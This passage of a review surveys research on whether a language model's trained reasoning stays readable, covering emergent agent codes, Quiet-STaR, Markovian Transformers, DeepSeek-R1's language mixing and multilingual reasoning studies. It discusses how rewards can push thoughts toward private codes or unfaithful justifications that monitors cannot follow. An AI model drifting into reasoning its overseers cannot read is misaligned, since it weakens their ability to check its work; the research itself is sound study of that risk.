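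A fixed listener can still have exploitable faults. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) found that writers exploit listeners that are too confident about unusual messages, and develop conventions that other listeners do not understand. Using an ensemble of listeners prevented this semantic drift, since its members disagree about unusual messages and the ensemble is therefore less confident about them. Most methods that reward thoughts for prediction let the reader change, so they are closer to the translation game than to these experiments.

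There is little evidence on whether sharing weights keeps agents' messages readable, because most of the games use separate networks. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), the speaker and listener share no weights, start without any language and learn only from success, and they invent their own code. Lewis and colleagues' negotiator used one set of parameters to both read and write messages, but its English still deteriorated when both copies learned. Sharing weights is therefore not enough in itself to preserve English. But that network was tiny and had learned all its English from a few thousand dialogues about hats and balls, so it had little ordinary usage to keep the meanings of its words from changing.

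The same reservation applies to every number from this period. Lee and colleagues' writer had a single layer of 256 units and had learned English from one collection of talks, so a few thousand noisy updates could overwrite much of what it had learned. A modern language model starts with a much firmer grounding in English, but it has also learned many more alternatives to plain English.

Language drift still occurs in models with strong pretraining. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) applies this literature's term to single models rewarded for correct answers, and describes increasing drift in the most capable systems. Its own example is a small model trained on school mathematics, with no partner and no reader of its reasoning but itself. Both the style of the reasoning and the meaning of some words changed.

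## 2024: thoughts learned from ordinary text, and what they looked like

Quiet-STaR was the first method to teach a pretrained language model to reason from general text by rewarding thoughts that helped predict what came next. It is named after STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method that samples rationales for questions with known answers and trains the model on those that led to the right answer. To let a model learn from any document, Zelikman and colleagues replaced the known answer with the document's next words. They trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, mainly on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages.

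The model writes a thought after every token of the document. All thoughts in a run have the same fixed length, for example 8, 12 or 16 tokens. After each thought, the model predicts the next few tokens of the document. The thought's reward is the log-probability of those tokens minus the average log-probability across all the thoughts sampled at the same position.

A small extra network, the mixing head, limits how much a thought can affect the prediction. The language model calculates scores for the next token with and without the thought, and the mixing head outputs the weight for averaging the two sets. This reduces the harm early in training, when thoughts still make predictions worse. A loss on ordinary text also trains the model to keep predicting documents well.

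The averaging also weakens any effect the reward has on the thoughts' language. In the earlier example about Anna, the readable sentence raised the probability of "shop" from 0.20 to 0.50, and the fragment raised it to 0.55. If we treat all other words as a single alternative and give the thought a weight of 0.1, the mixed probabilities are 0.223 and 0.227, and the fragment's advantage in reward falls from 0.095 to 0.016.

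After this training, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The model had not trained on either set of questions, so the thoughts, or the training that produced them, improved its answers.

### The published thoughts

Zelikman and colleagues printed three examples. In the first, a web page is explaining how magnesium reacts with nitrogen, and the text so far ends with "As do many active metals, magnesium nitride can be". The model's thought begins with a stray "1 --," and continues "so the equation of the reaction that forms magnesium nitride is", followed by a formula that breaks off at the arrow. The page's next words are "formed by heating the metal".

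Apart from its first characters, this thought is good English. It breaks off mid-sentence because it had reached its fixed length, so the missing end is not a sign of drift. Zelikman and colleagues think the thought helped because it showed that the reaction starts from magnesium, which makes "heating the metal" easier to predict. They may be right, but the same unbalanced equation was already at the top of the page, and the thought contains the word "forms" just before "formed" appears on the page. Someone would have to delete the formula, keep "forms" and measure the reward again to find out whether the chemistry or the vocabulary improved the prediction.

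The second example comes from a page on proofs, which explains that showing two sets to be equal takes two steps. After the words "tends to", in a sentence about the first step, the model writes the thought "in some sense - to be the more difficult". The page itself continues with "trickiest for students". The thought is a readable draft of the next words, close in meaning to the real text, and contains no reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues call such thoughts near-continuations and report that in some cases they were the most useful ones.

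Drafts like these indirectly link a reward for predicting ordinary text to the use of ordinary language. If the best way to predict a sentence is often to write something like it first, the model's thoughts will tend to resemble the document. Those thoughts will be only as readable as the document, and the link disappears where working something out improves prediction more than drafting a guess at the text.

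The third thought comes from the middle of a CommonsenseQA question about talking to the same person about the same thing over and over. Before the question is complete, the model writes an answer option, "(a) a one-to-one correlation", and the beginning of a second, "(b) a one-to". The real text continues "something someone can what?", so the thought is wrong as a prediction of the next words, although answer options do come after the question. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the model did not use this thought to predict the final answer.

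None of the three thoughts is a complete sentence. A human can follow all of them, but only the one about magnesium might contain a step of reasoning. The first two also contain a dash, possibly because, before training, the team set the marker that opens a thought to the model's internal representation of a long dash. They chose it because writers often use a dash to signal a pause. After a dash, a model tends to write an aside in the document's style, so training started with a strong cue for ordinary prose.

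The examples in *Fast Quiet-STaR* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) look worse. The paper presents a method that trains the thought tokens away, but these examples come from the original Quiet-STaR, which the group first retrained with eight-token thoughts. On a problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fiber and half that much white, the model's thought after the word "half" was "1 1", and its thought just before the answer was "Q: The". The first might be a failed attempt at one half, and the second looks like the start of another exercise. Huang and colleagues take such thoughts as a sign that the model had not yet properly learned to think. That is more plausible than a private code, given how little training the model had received.

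### The stated position on readability

The examples are consistent with Zelikman and colleagues' modest expectation that thoughts would stay partly understandable without explicit regularization. The researchers are more cautious about what a readable thought reveals. In their ethics statement, they write that it is impossible to know whether the reasoning a model expresses accurately represents its internal processing, and that there are no safeguards against harmful or biased reasoning if that reasoning is useful to the model. They conclude that it is unclear what anyone should use the thoughts for, beyond improving language modeling.

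The team chose the shared network to avoid the unstable training that separate output layers had caused, so readability was a by-product. Training was unstable because the value of a thought depends on how the network uses it, while the network learns how to use thoughts from the thoughts themselves. Zelikman and colleagues found that the instability got worse as the path from thought to prediction became more complex. A team that solved the instability in another way could separate the two roles and lose this protection without noticing.

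### Clues in the ablations

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributed. Several of Quiet-STaR's ablations are relevant to language, although the team ran them for other reasons.

One experiment varied how many future tokens counted towards the reward. With 12-token thoughts, scoring on more than one token raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 3.1 on CommonsenseQA. Going beyond two tokens did not raise accuracy further, but thoughts scored on more tokens appeared more coherent.

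One plausible explanation is that a stray digit or a repeated keyword may be enough of a cue to help the model predict a single token, while a thought that helps it predict a whole phrase works better if it resembles a phrase. If this is right, a developer can make thoughts more readable by changing how much upcoming text the reward covers, without rewarding readability itself. The observation rests on the team's impression of the samples, and the team called for more specific evaluations of quality.

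In another run the team removed the mixing head and always predicted from the text with the thought inserted. The model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts, and its benchmark scores did not improve. If the thoughts don't affect the model's predictions, they all earn the same reward. Each one's difference from the average is then zero, so the learning rule doesn't change how the model writes them. Such a model could still write good English after any amount of training, but that wouldn't show what happens to thoughts that do affect predictions.

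Even with the mixing head, most thoughts had little effect on prediction. The average improvement per token was small, but it was larger for a small share of difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. The reward therefore directly influenced only a minority of thoughts, though any change in their style can spread to the others because the same weights produce them all.

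The most suggestive clue is that benchmark accuracy rose and later fell in several runs. Zelikman and colleagues suspect that the roles of the thought tokens changed over time, since nothing trained them to stay useful for these particular tests. When Huang and colleagues retrained Quiet-STaR for 150 steps, accuracy on GSM8K also peaked, near step 100, and then fell.

A change in the role of thought tokens would be a form of language drift, though the thoughts might look the same. Alternatively, the model could have specialized in web pages and become worse at answering questions in general, while using thoughts the same way throughout. Giving thoughts from late in training to an earlier copy of the model would help distinguish these explanations. If the earlier copy predicted ordinary documents much worse from those thoughts than the late copy did, the model had probably developed new conventions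 for writing and using them.

### What the model wrote openly

Thoughts can also influence the text a model shows its user. In a small study, the team asked three models, five times each, how much Janet earns a day if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The original Mistral reached the right answer, $18, in one of its five solutions. A Mistral trained on the same web pages without thoughts also got one right but rambled in the others, once through a long imaginary classroom conversation. The Quiet-STaR model got four right.

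The model's English was grammatical and clear but oddly flat. It would write that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day and then add "This is the total number of eggs." The solution that failed repeated, in six consecutive numbered steps, that the number of eggs she sells is 16 - 3 - 4. The reward never scored these visible solutions, but the same weights produce both the solutions and the thoughts. Since the comparison model was trained on the same pages, the change in style probably comes from the thoughts or from training on them. On a larger sample of 128 test problems, silent thoughts raised accuracy from 40.6% to 47.7% with a majority vote over eight solutions.

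### Why these samples can't settle the question

The team chose the web-page examples because those thoughts had helped. These few examples show that useful thoughts can be readable, but not how many were. Estimating that would require a random sample of thoughts from several points in training, with the reward for each.

Training was also very short. Huang and colleagues put it at about 0.2 million tokens, which matches 100 steps of eight 256-token passages. The writer produced hundreds of thousands of thoughts, but the network's parameters changed only 100 times. By comparison, the English of Lu and colleagues' translation agents collapsed only after about 150,000 steps.

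Each of those changes was tiny. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales every gradient, so a parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large the reward. At Quiet-STaR's learning rate of one millionth, 100 steps can move a parameter by about 0.0001. The benchmark gains show that such changes, spread over billions of parameters, can alter behavior. A private word meaning requires more, because the writer has to adopt the new usage and the reader has to learn it, and 100 steps this small may have been too few for either.

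Finally, the team applied the method to only one size of model, with 7 billion parameters. A larger model could have a better grasp of ordinary usage, or it could be better at exploiting unusual text, and we can't tell from this experiment which effect would be stronger.

### Hiding the document from the reader

In Quiet-STaR the reader always sees the document, so it can ignore a thought and still predict almost as well. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) removed that option in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* by making the reader predict the later text from the thought alone. A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its present state, which here is the thought. An early abstract, titled *Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, describes the aim as making a sender informative to a receiver, where informativeness is how much the sender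 helps the receiver predict.

The writer again has a passage or a question that the reader lacks, and has to fit what matters into a short text. That gap in information drove much of the drift between communicating agents, so this setup is a good place to check whether a strong pretrained model is prone to the kind of code that turned "child" into "punk".

The reward is

r(T) = log p(text | T) − log p_ref(text | T_ref)

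The first term is the log-probability of the correct text when the network being trained predicts it from the thought T alone. The second is the same log-probability for a frozen copy of the original model, which writes its own thought, T_ref, and predicts from that. REINFORCE changes how the trained network writes thoughts, and a direct gradient of the reward changes how the same network predicts from them.

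Viteri and colleagues applied the method to Wikipedia and to sets of questions. On Wikipedia, the writer reads 200 tokens and has 50 tokens for its thought, and the reader predicts the next 100 tokens from that thought. For questions, the writer has 50 to 150 tokens.

### Safeguards against a private code

Viteri and colleagues describe two ways a thought could be rewarded without containing any readable reasoning. A powerful enough writer could work out the answer silently and put it straight into the thought. Or, if the reader is powerful enough, the writer could encode the whole question in some unnatural form, and the reader could decode it and solve it alone.

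Several things stand in the way:

- The length limit keeps the Wikipedia writer from copying out the continuation, even if it could guess it, because 50 tokens cannot hold 100.
- Limited computation is the argument for questions, where the thought is long enough to hold the answer. The network is supposed to be unable to solve a hard problem while it reads it, so it needs the thought for the work.
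- A KL penalty with β = 0.1 ties the writer to the original model.
- Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. The team also capped the size of each update. Both measures were meant to keep training from damaging the model's command of language beyond repair.
- The prompt asks for ordinary prose, more or less. For mathematics it tells the model to work through the problem step by step, and for Wikipedia to compress its understanding of the text.

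The team adds that gradient descent itself is biased towards natural language, because sensible reasoning is easier to discover than a cipher. The same consideration made a wholesale switch to the "Tuesday" code unlikely, but it does little to rule out gradual change in either case.

The frozen copy restrains the writer only through the KL penalty. The copy's own thought has no influence on the language. All thoughts in a batch are written for the same question, so the second term of the formula is the same for each of them and cancels when the method subtracts their average reward.

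A β of 0.1 is high compared with the values of zero to 0.001 in the larger studies that followed. But its effective strength varies, because the method divides each reward by the standard deviation σ of the rewards in the batch. Maximizing r/σ with a penalty of β gives the same result as maximizing r with a penalty of βσ. If the rewards of the thoughts for a question have a standard deviation of 0.05, the effective coefficient is only 0.005, which is below the 0.0103 at which the fragment overtook the sentence in the example of Anna. The penalty therefore gives the least protection when all the thoughts are about equally good, and a small, consistent advantage for clipped or odd phrasing could then have a large effect.

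### What the thoughts achieved

The team used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for the main experiments. For comparison, they trained a second version whose reader could also see the question.

| Task | Before training | Reader sees only the thought | Reader also sees the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
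| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, with nearly all of the drop on MMLU and GSM8K. The method was less effective with other combinations of model and text. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but hardly at all on Wikipedia, where the normalized log-probability of the continuation rose from −3.03 to −3.01, compared with a rise from −3.20 to −2.56 for Llama.

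One variant is relevant to whether the writer and reader develop a private code. When Viteri and colleagues left out the direct gradient that trains the reader, mean accuracy was still 62.0%, and accuracy on GSM8K was 5 points higher than with the full method. So most of the gain did not depend on directly training the reader to understand its writer. The reader still changed, because it shares weights with the writer.

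Printed thoughts from late in training suggest that much of the gain came from learning to get to the point within the length limit. Asked to add fifteen numbers, the untrained model filled the available space with advice, such as adding them in groups of two or three, and never added anything. The trained model wrote "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83." and continued to the correct total of 761. For a problem about the weights of two frogs, the trained model wrote four complete and correct sentences, while the untrained model ran out of space after restating the facts.

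After the total of 761, the thought continues with "Spoiler: to solve the problem, just add continuously, like a summarized version, to" and stops mid-sentence. These words come too late to help with the sum. They look like the kind of residue the learning rule can leave behind.

The Wikipedia example is the closest to a thought on ordinary text. The passage defines apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death. The trained writer produced a remark about cellular processes, the label "Compressed text" and a shortened version of the passage in normal sentences, leaving out the mention of yeast. The thought ends with "cell changes an". The passage also stops partway through the word "and", and its real continuation begins "d death". The cut-off word probably helps the reader predict the next letters, so this small departure from correct English seems to have a function. A human who saw only the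 thought would not guess it, since the ending looks like a mistake.

The rest of that thought is a summary, with no prediction of the shrinking cells and broken-up DNA that the article goes on to describe. A reader who can't see the passage is helped most by recovering what it said, so the reward favors compression over inference, as it did for the hidden sentences of Miao and Blunsom. Encouragingly, the model wrote its summary in sentences, even though a list of keywords would have been shorter.

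To check that the reader relied on the thoughts, Viteri and colleagues damaged them by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off one end. On Wikipedia, the log-probability of the continuation fell by 0.60 more, on average, when the reader was given only the thought than when it also had the passage. On ARC-Challenge, the extra loss was 25 percentage points of accuracy. Addition problems were the exception, because a corrupted digit ruins the result in both conditions. This is unsurprising, since a reader that still has the question can recover from a damaged thought. The test confirms that the reader used the thoughts, which the Quiet-STaR samples could not show, but it doesn't show that the thoughts were readable, because a private code would be just as fragile.

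### Other models as readers

The more direct test for a private code is to give the thoughts to a model that had no part in the training. Viteri and colleagues took Llama's thoughts on GSM8K and measured how well Mistral, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini, and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could predict the answers from them. Over three training runs, these models' scores rose together with Llama's. In a second test, over six runs, Mistral's thoughts about Wikipedia became more useful to Llama as Mistral's training went on.

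The team regards the GPT-2 results as the strongest evidence. GPT-2 is far too weak to decode a sophisticated hidden message, so if the thoughts help it, they must be written in natural language.

This rules out a code that only the trained pair can use. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning, because the printed solutions to mathematics problems end by stating the answer. GPT-2 could simply repeat the number after "Therefore", even if everything before it were gibberish. Blanking out the final answer before giving GPT-2 the thought would make the test much harder to pass. The Wikipedia thoughts have no final answer to copy, but the outside reader in that test was another modern model of similar size, which may respond to the same odd cues.

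The thoughts could also be partly in a private code even if both models' scores rise together. If Llama's score improved by 2 and Mistral's by 1.2, both curves would go up, and the gap could come from conventions that only Llama had learned or from other differences between the two models. The share of the training gain that disappears when an outside model reads the thoughts, as in the earlier swap between systems that describe activations, would be more informative than the correlation.

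Another model's success in using the thoughts is only an indirect measure of whether people can understand them, because language models can use clipped notes and mixed languages that many people would struggle with. Viteri and colleagues leave direct studies with human readers to future work. They also don't claim that the thoughts are fully faithful. Hiding the question ensures that a thought is sufficient for the answer, but the model could have found the answer first and written a justification afterwards.

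An appendix to their paper proposes a version in which a person would help determine the reward. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what a camera will show. Developers would reward the AI for messages that enable a person to predict the camera's future frames, rather than ask it whether the diamond is safe. Unreadable messages would receive little reward because they wouldn't help the person predict. In the experiments, a language model takes the person's place.

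## 2025: reasoning models rewarded for correct answers begin to mix languages

Quiet-STaR was trained for only 100 steps. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described a training run with about a hundred times as many. A journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), followed in September. DeepSeek's model received an outcome reward, which trains a model to increase the same quantity as a predictive reward does.

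The model, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters trained only to predict text, most of it Chinese and English. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because the team suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They prompted the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer. They rewarded correct answers and proper use of the markers, with equal weight on each.

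The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Its thoughts grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", used in their ordinary senses, became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. But the thoughts became hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspects that the mixing occurred because the pretraining data contained both languages.

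The run did have a KL penalty, with β at 0.001. However, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The formula for the optimum shows why this matters. If training reaches the optimum within one 400-step window, it multiplies the probability of each thought by exp(r/β), up to a constant. The next window starts from the result and multiplies again. After n windows, with the rewards held fixed,

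π_n(T) ∝ π_0(T) · exp(n · r(T)/β)

This is the optimum for a reference model that never changes and a coefficient of β/n. The 10,400 steps contain 26 windows, so the equivalent coefficient would be 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. Real training won't reach the optimum in every window, but a moving reference model still slows drift without limiting the total.

### Two repairs

DeepSeek then built R1, a version meant for users, and changed the training in two ways to make its thoughts readable.

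The first, which DeepSeek calls a cold start, was supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning. The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the thoughts in a conversational style. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, then rewrote more of them in that style and was also told to translate each thought into the language of the question, and people checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the vivid style of R1's thoughts mostly reflects these choices by the company, and that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

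The second was a language-consistency reward, equal to the fraction of words in the thought that were in the target language. DeepSeek added it to the reward for a correct answer. The table shows the model's scores over the course of training, in percent.

| Test | R1-Zero | Readable examples only | Then reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
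| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics competition) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The fall from 77.9 to 59.0 on AIME doesn't show how much readability lowers performance, because the model that scored 59.0 started from the same base as R1-Zero and had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The model in the next column is a fairer comparison, and it scored lower than R1-Zero in mathematics and science but higher in programming. These two models still differ in more than language, since R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 GPU hours and R1's took 41,000.

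To measure the effect of the language reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model's thoughts stayed consistent in language with the reward and gradually became less consistent without it. With the reward, mathematics scores were comparable and programming scores were slightly lower. This is weak evidence that mixing languages helps reasoning, though later papers often cite it for that claim. The loss was slight and appeared on only one of two benchmarks, in one small model.

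The formula may explain why performance fell only slightly. If 10 words in a 1,000-word thought are foreign, the reward falls by 0.01, so using those words still raises the expected reward if they increase the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. A useful technical term can meet that condition. A thought entirely in the wrong language loses 1, as much as a wrong answer does, so training discourages a complete switch.

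The learning rule adds to this on easy questions. DeepSeek used GRPO, a descendant of REINFORCE, to compare the rewards of 16 outputs for each question. Like the Markovian method, GRPO divides the differences by the rewards' standard deviation. When all 16 answers are correct, the rewards may differ only because of the share of words in the target language, and the division turns even small differences into a strong training signal.

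The language reward checks only which language a word belongs to. The thought "Anna needs Tuesday" would receive full marks.

### How fast a language can disappear

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) tracked the change step by step in three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They trained the models with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers, and measured what share of the words in the output were in the language of the question. These are six of the fifteen combinations of model and language.

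| Model | Language | Accuracy before and after | Words in that language before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Korean | 6.6% → 46.5% | 93.7% → 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Japanese | 56.0% → 62.6% | 97.0% → 96.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

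OLMo, whose pretraining data was mostly English, switched to English from all five languages. Llama and Qwen kept Chinese and Japanese, which are common in pretraining data, but each lost one of the two rarest languages. Llama stopped using Ukrainian between steps 100 and 250, just as its accuracy jumped.

A simple model explains why the switch is so sudden. Suppose a model thinks in English in a share x of its attempts and in Ukrainian in the rest, with success rates s_E and s_U. Its expected reward is x · s_E + (1 − x) · s_U. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of choosing English, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to that parameter is

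x(1 − x) · (s_E − s_U)

The factor x(1 − x) is 0.0099 when 1% of attempts are in English and 0.25 when 50% are, so the same advantage changes the parameter about 25 times faster at 50%. The share of English therefore rises slowly for a long time and then quickly, and a check of the thoughts shortly before the switch would find almost nothing wrong.

The gradient also depends on how much better the model reasons in English. Qwen kept 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps on GSM8K. With harder problems mixed in, this fell to 14.5%, while accuracy on MATH500, a harder test, rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. Chance probably matters too, because a run with few early English attempts stays longer on the flat part of the curve. This might partly explain why Llama kept its Thai but lost its Ukrainian. Its accuracy rose about as much in Thai as in Ukrainian, so a large gain did not require abandoning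 the language.

Several remedies kept Llama's thoughts in Ukrainian. One lowers the temperature at which the model samples its thoughts during training, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. Another restricts that sampling to the most probable tokens (those that together hold 80% of the probability). A third trains the model on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English together.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian words | MATH500 accuracy | Ukrainian words |
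|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 82.9% | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% | 5.6% |
| With lower temperature | 65.6% | 81.2% | 37.4% | 81.0% |
| With the most probable tokens only | 64.2% | 81.9% | 35.8% | 83.2% |
| With four training languages | 63.5% | 79.6% | 33.2% | 77.5% |

The runs that stayed in Ukrainian kept 10 to 12 points of the 17-point gain on the easier test, but almost none of the gain on the harder one. Llama got better at reasoning in Ukrainian about simple problems, while its improvement on hard ones came from reasoning in English.

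A language-consistency reward also prevented nearly all of the collapse, but accuracy improved noticeably less than in the unconstrained run. For Qwen on a Korean general-knowledge test, the reward raised the share of Korean words from 71.6% to 75.2% and lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 31.0%.

Keeping a model to the language of the question can reduce accuracy much more than this. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind Fast Quiet-STaR, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on German problems in *Beyond English-Centric Training*. Its average score across six languages on a translated MATH500 was 61.4%. Adding a prompt and a reward for staying in the language of the question cut this to 52.0%. The language reward had the same weight as correctness and depended only on the main language of the whole response, so it was cruder than DeepSeek's reward,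 which used the share of words in the target language. The prompt alone barely lowered this model's score, to 60.5%, but it was only partly effective. It raised the share of Chinese questions answered in Chinese from 4.8% to 52.4%, but the model still answered none of the German questions in German.

### Forcing the language of a thought

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) surveyed when models mix languages before testing how changing the language of a trained model's thoughts affects its answers. The survey used questions in 15 languages and measured mixing by the entropy of the languages in a model's thoughts, which is zero if every line is in the same language. Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. It also increased with difficulty. In one 70-billion-parameter version of R1, the entropy rose from 0.11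 on elementary mathematics to 0.39 on college mathematics. The final answers mostly stayed in the user's language.

They then blocked all tokens outside a chosen script while the model was thinking, but not while it was answering. They tested this on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth.

- For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, forcing the thought into Latin or Chinese characters raised accuracy. For Hindi, the Latin script brought relative gains of 44% to 115%. Forcing the question's own script gave the worst results.
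- For questions in English, French and Chinese, the question's own script did about as well as no restriction, and switching to the other script lowered accuracy.
- Allowing Latin and Chinese characters together did no better than allowing only one of them.

The last result suggests that most of the benefit comes from thinking in a language the model knows well. If alternating between English and Chinese were useful in itself, a model that could use both should have beaten a model limited to one.

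Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a gentler method, starting each thought with a sentence in the question's language stating that the model would think in that language. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this often led to lower accuracy than just asking the model to use the language, which it tended not to do. In Yoruba, for instance, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 fell from 26% to 8%.

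However, starting the thought in the question's language raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter version, the largest they tested, in nine of fifteen languages, including Bengali (51% to 62%), Hindi (65% to 75%) and Spanish (68% to 79%). It lowered accuracy in four. The same model did worst on Hindi logic puzzles when Wang and colleagues confined it to the Hindi script, so whether accuracy falls evidently depends on the task and perhaps on the method. A model with a better command of a language also gains less by switching to another.

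### Does switching between Chinese and English help?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, make the strongest case that mixing languages helps a model reason. They studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. It mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems, but in only 0.6% of those to the English versions. So nearly all of the mixing was English appearing in Chinese thoughts.

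When Li and colleagues blocked English tokens on the Chinese problems, accuracy fell by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points. But on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better with Chinese-only thoughts than with mixed ones. The team suggests that the model is better at these questions in Chinese but still switches to English out of habit. They also concede that blocking tokens can itself hurt performance.

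They next trained a small network to predict from QwQ's activations whether a language switch would help, and used it to block some switches and force others. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the exam questions. About two-thirds of the interventions on the exam questions pushed towards English, although Chinese was the better language overall. These results suggest that some individual switches help, though the gains were small and varied a lot between test splits.

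Some evidence suggests that mixing languages does not generally improve accuracy. Li's team and Wang's both cite an earlier experiment on logic puzzles in which responses without mixing were more accurate. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that more frequent switching in the reasoning had no significant effect on accuracy. Together with the script experiments, these results suggest that mixing helps mainly when it brings in a language or term the model handles better.

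### Selection or the pull of the data

If language mixing came only from the pretraining data, models trained from the same base model should mix about equally whatever the reward. If the reward selects for mixing, it should increase where switching languages increases the reward. In the cleanest comparison, by Huang and colleagues, the base model answered 94.5% of German questions in German. That share was 96.2% after reinforcement learning on English problems, but zero after reinforcement learning on German problems, when the model answered mostly in English.

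This happens because the reward only compares thoughts about the same problem. On an English problem, it compares English thoughts with one another, so the model learns nothing about how to treat a German question. On a German problem, it compares English thoughts with German ones and favors the English ones more often. The pretraining data was the same in both cases, so the reward must have caused the change. Supervised fine-tuning on German solutions kept German at 99.1%. Rewarding the model for switching away from the question's language did no better than letting it choose freely.

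Li and colleagues also saw reinforcement learning favor language mixing in a smaller model. Mixing increased during training, and mixed responses scored better than single-language responses to the same question. Their comparison of finished models is less clear. Among Alibaba's models, mixing on Chinese problems rose from 14.8% in the base model to 77.4% in QwQ-32B-Preview. But R1-Zero mixed languages in only 10.9% of cases and R1 in 27.1%, although DeepSeek's account suggests that R1 should mix less. The team generated responses by always taking the most probable next token, which may have hidden switches that appear when a model samples normally.

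There is also good evidence that mixing can arise without a reward. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models by supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1-style reasoning. Wang and colleagues found more mixing in these models than in the ones they were built from. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the entropy on logic puzzles rose from 0.07 to 0.23. The fine-tuning used no reward, and DeepSeek had removed mixed-language reasoning from the examples. The most likely cause is that the models learned to reason at length almost entirely from English and Chinese text, and then used those languages for questions in Hindi or Arabic too.

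Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models with the logit lens, which converts the activations in a middle layer into the word the network would output if it stopped there. For Hindi questions, these words were mostly in Latin script until the last few layers. Across difficulty levels, the share of each script in the layers closely tracked its share in the written thoughts. This fits the idea that the model already favors English internally, but some of the match is automatic, because a network that is about to write an English word will have English in its layers.

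Pretraining therefore determines which language a model reasons in best, and rewarding correct answers strengthens the model's preference for that language when the question is in another one. The reward mainly affects which language the model uses. There is weaker evidence that it favors particular foreign words because they are useful.

### Foreign words with public meanings

Reasoning that mixes languages can still be readable. One German problem asks how much a school club earns by selling biscuits (*Kekse*), cupcakes and brownies. Huang and colleagues' model, trained on German problems, wrote in English that "They sold 54 Kekse at a rate of 3 Kekse for $1" and reached the correct profit of $78. Anyone who knows both languages, or has a dictionary, can follow this. The reasoning of the version trained to stay in German is harder to follow. It called the sets of three biscuits *Doppelsätze*,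 or double sets, and arrived at the wrong profit of $76.

The switches that Li and colleagues describe are mostly of this kind. QwQ inserts "undefined" into a Chinese sentence about division by zero, where one Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless" and another can suggest that something has not been defined yet. The English word is more precise and takes one token instead of two. Other switches bring in technical terms such as "polynomial long division" or stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes the model changes language completely when it gets stuck, but it usually still fails to solve the problem.

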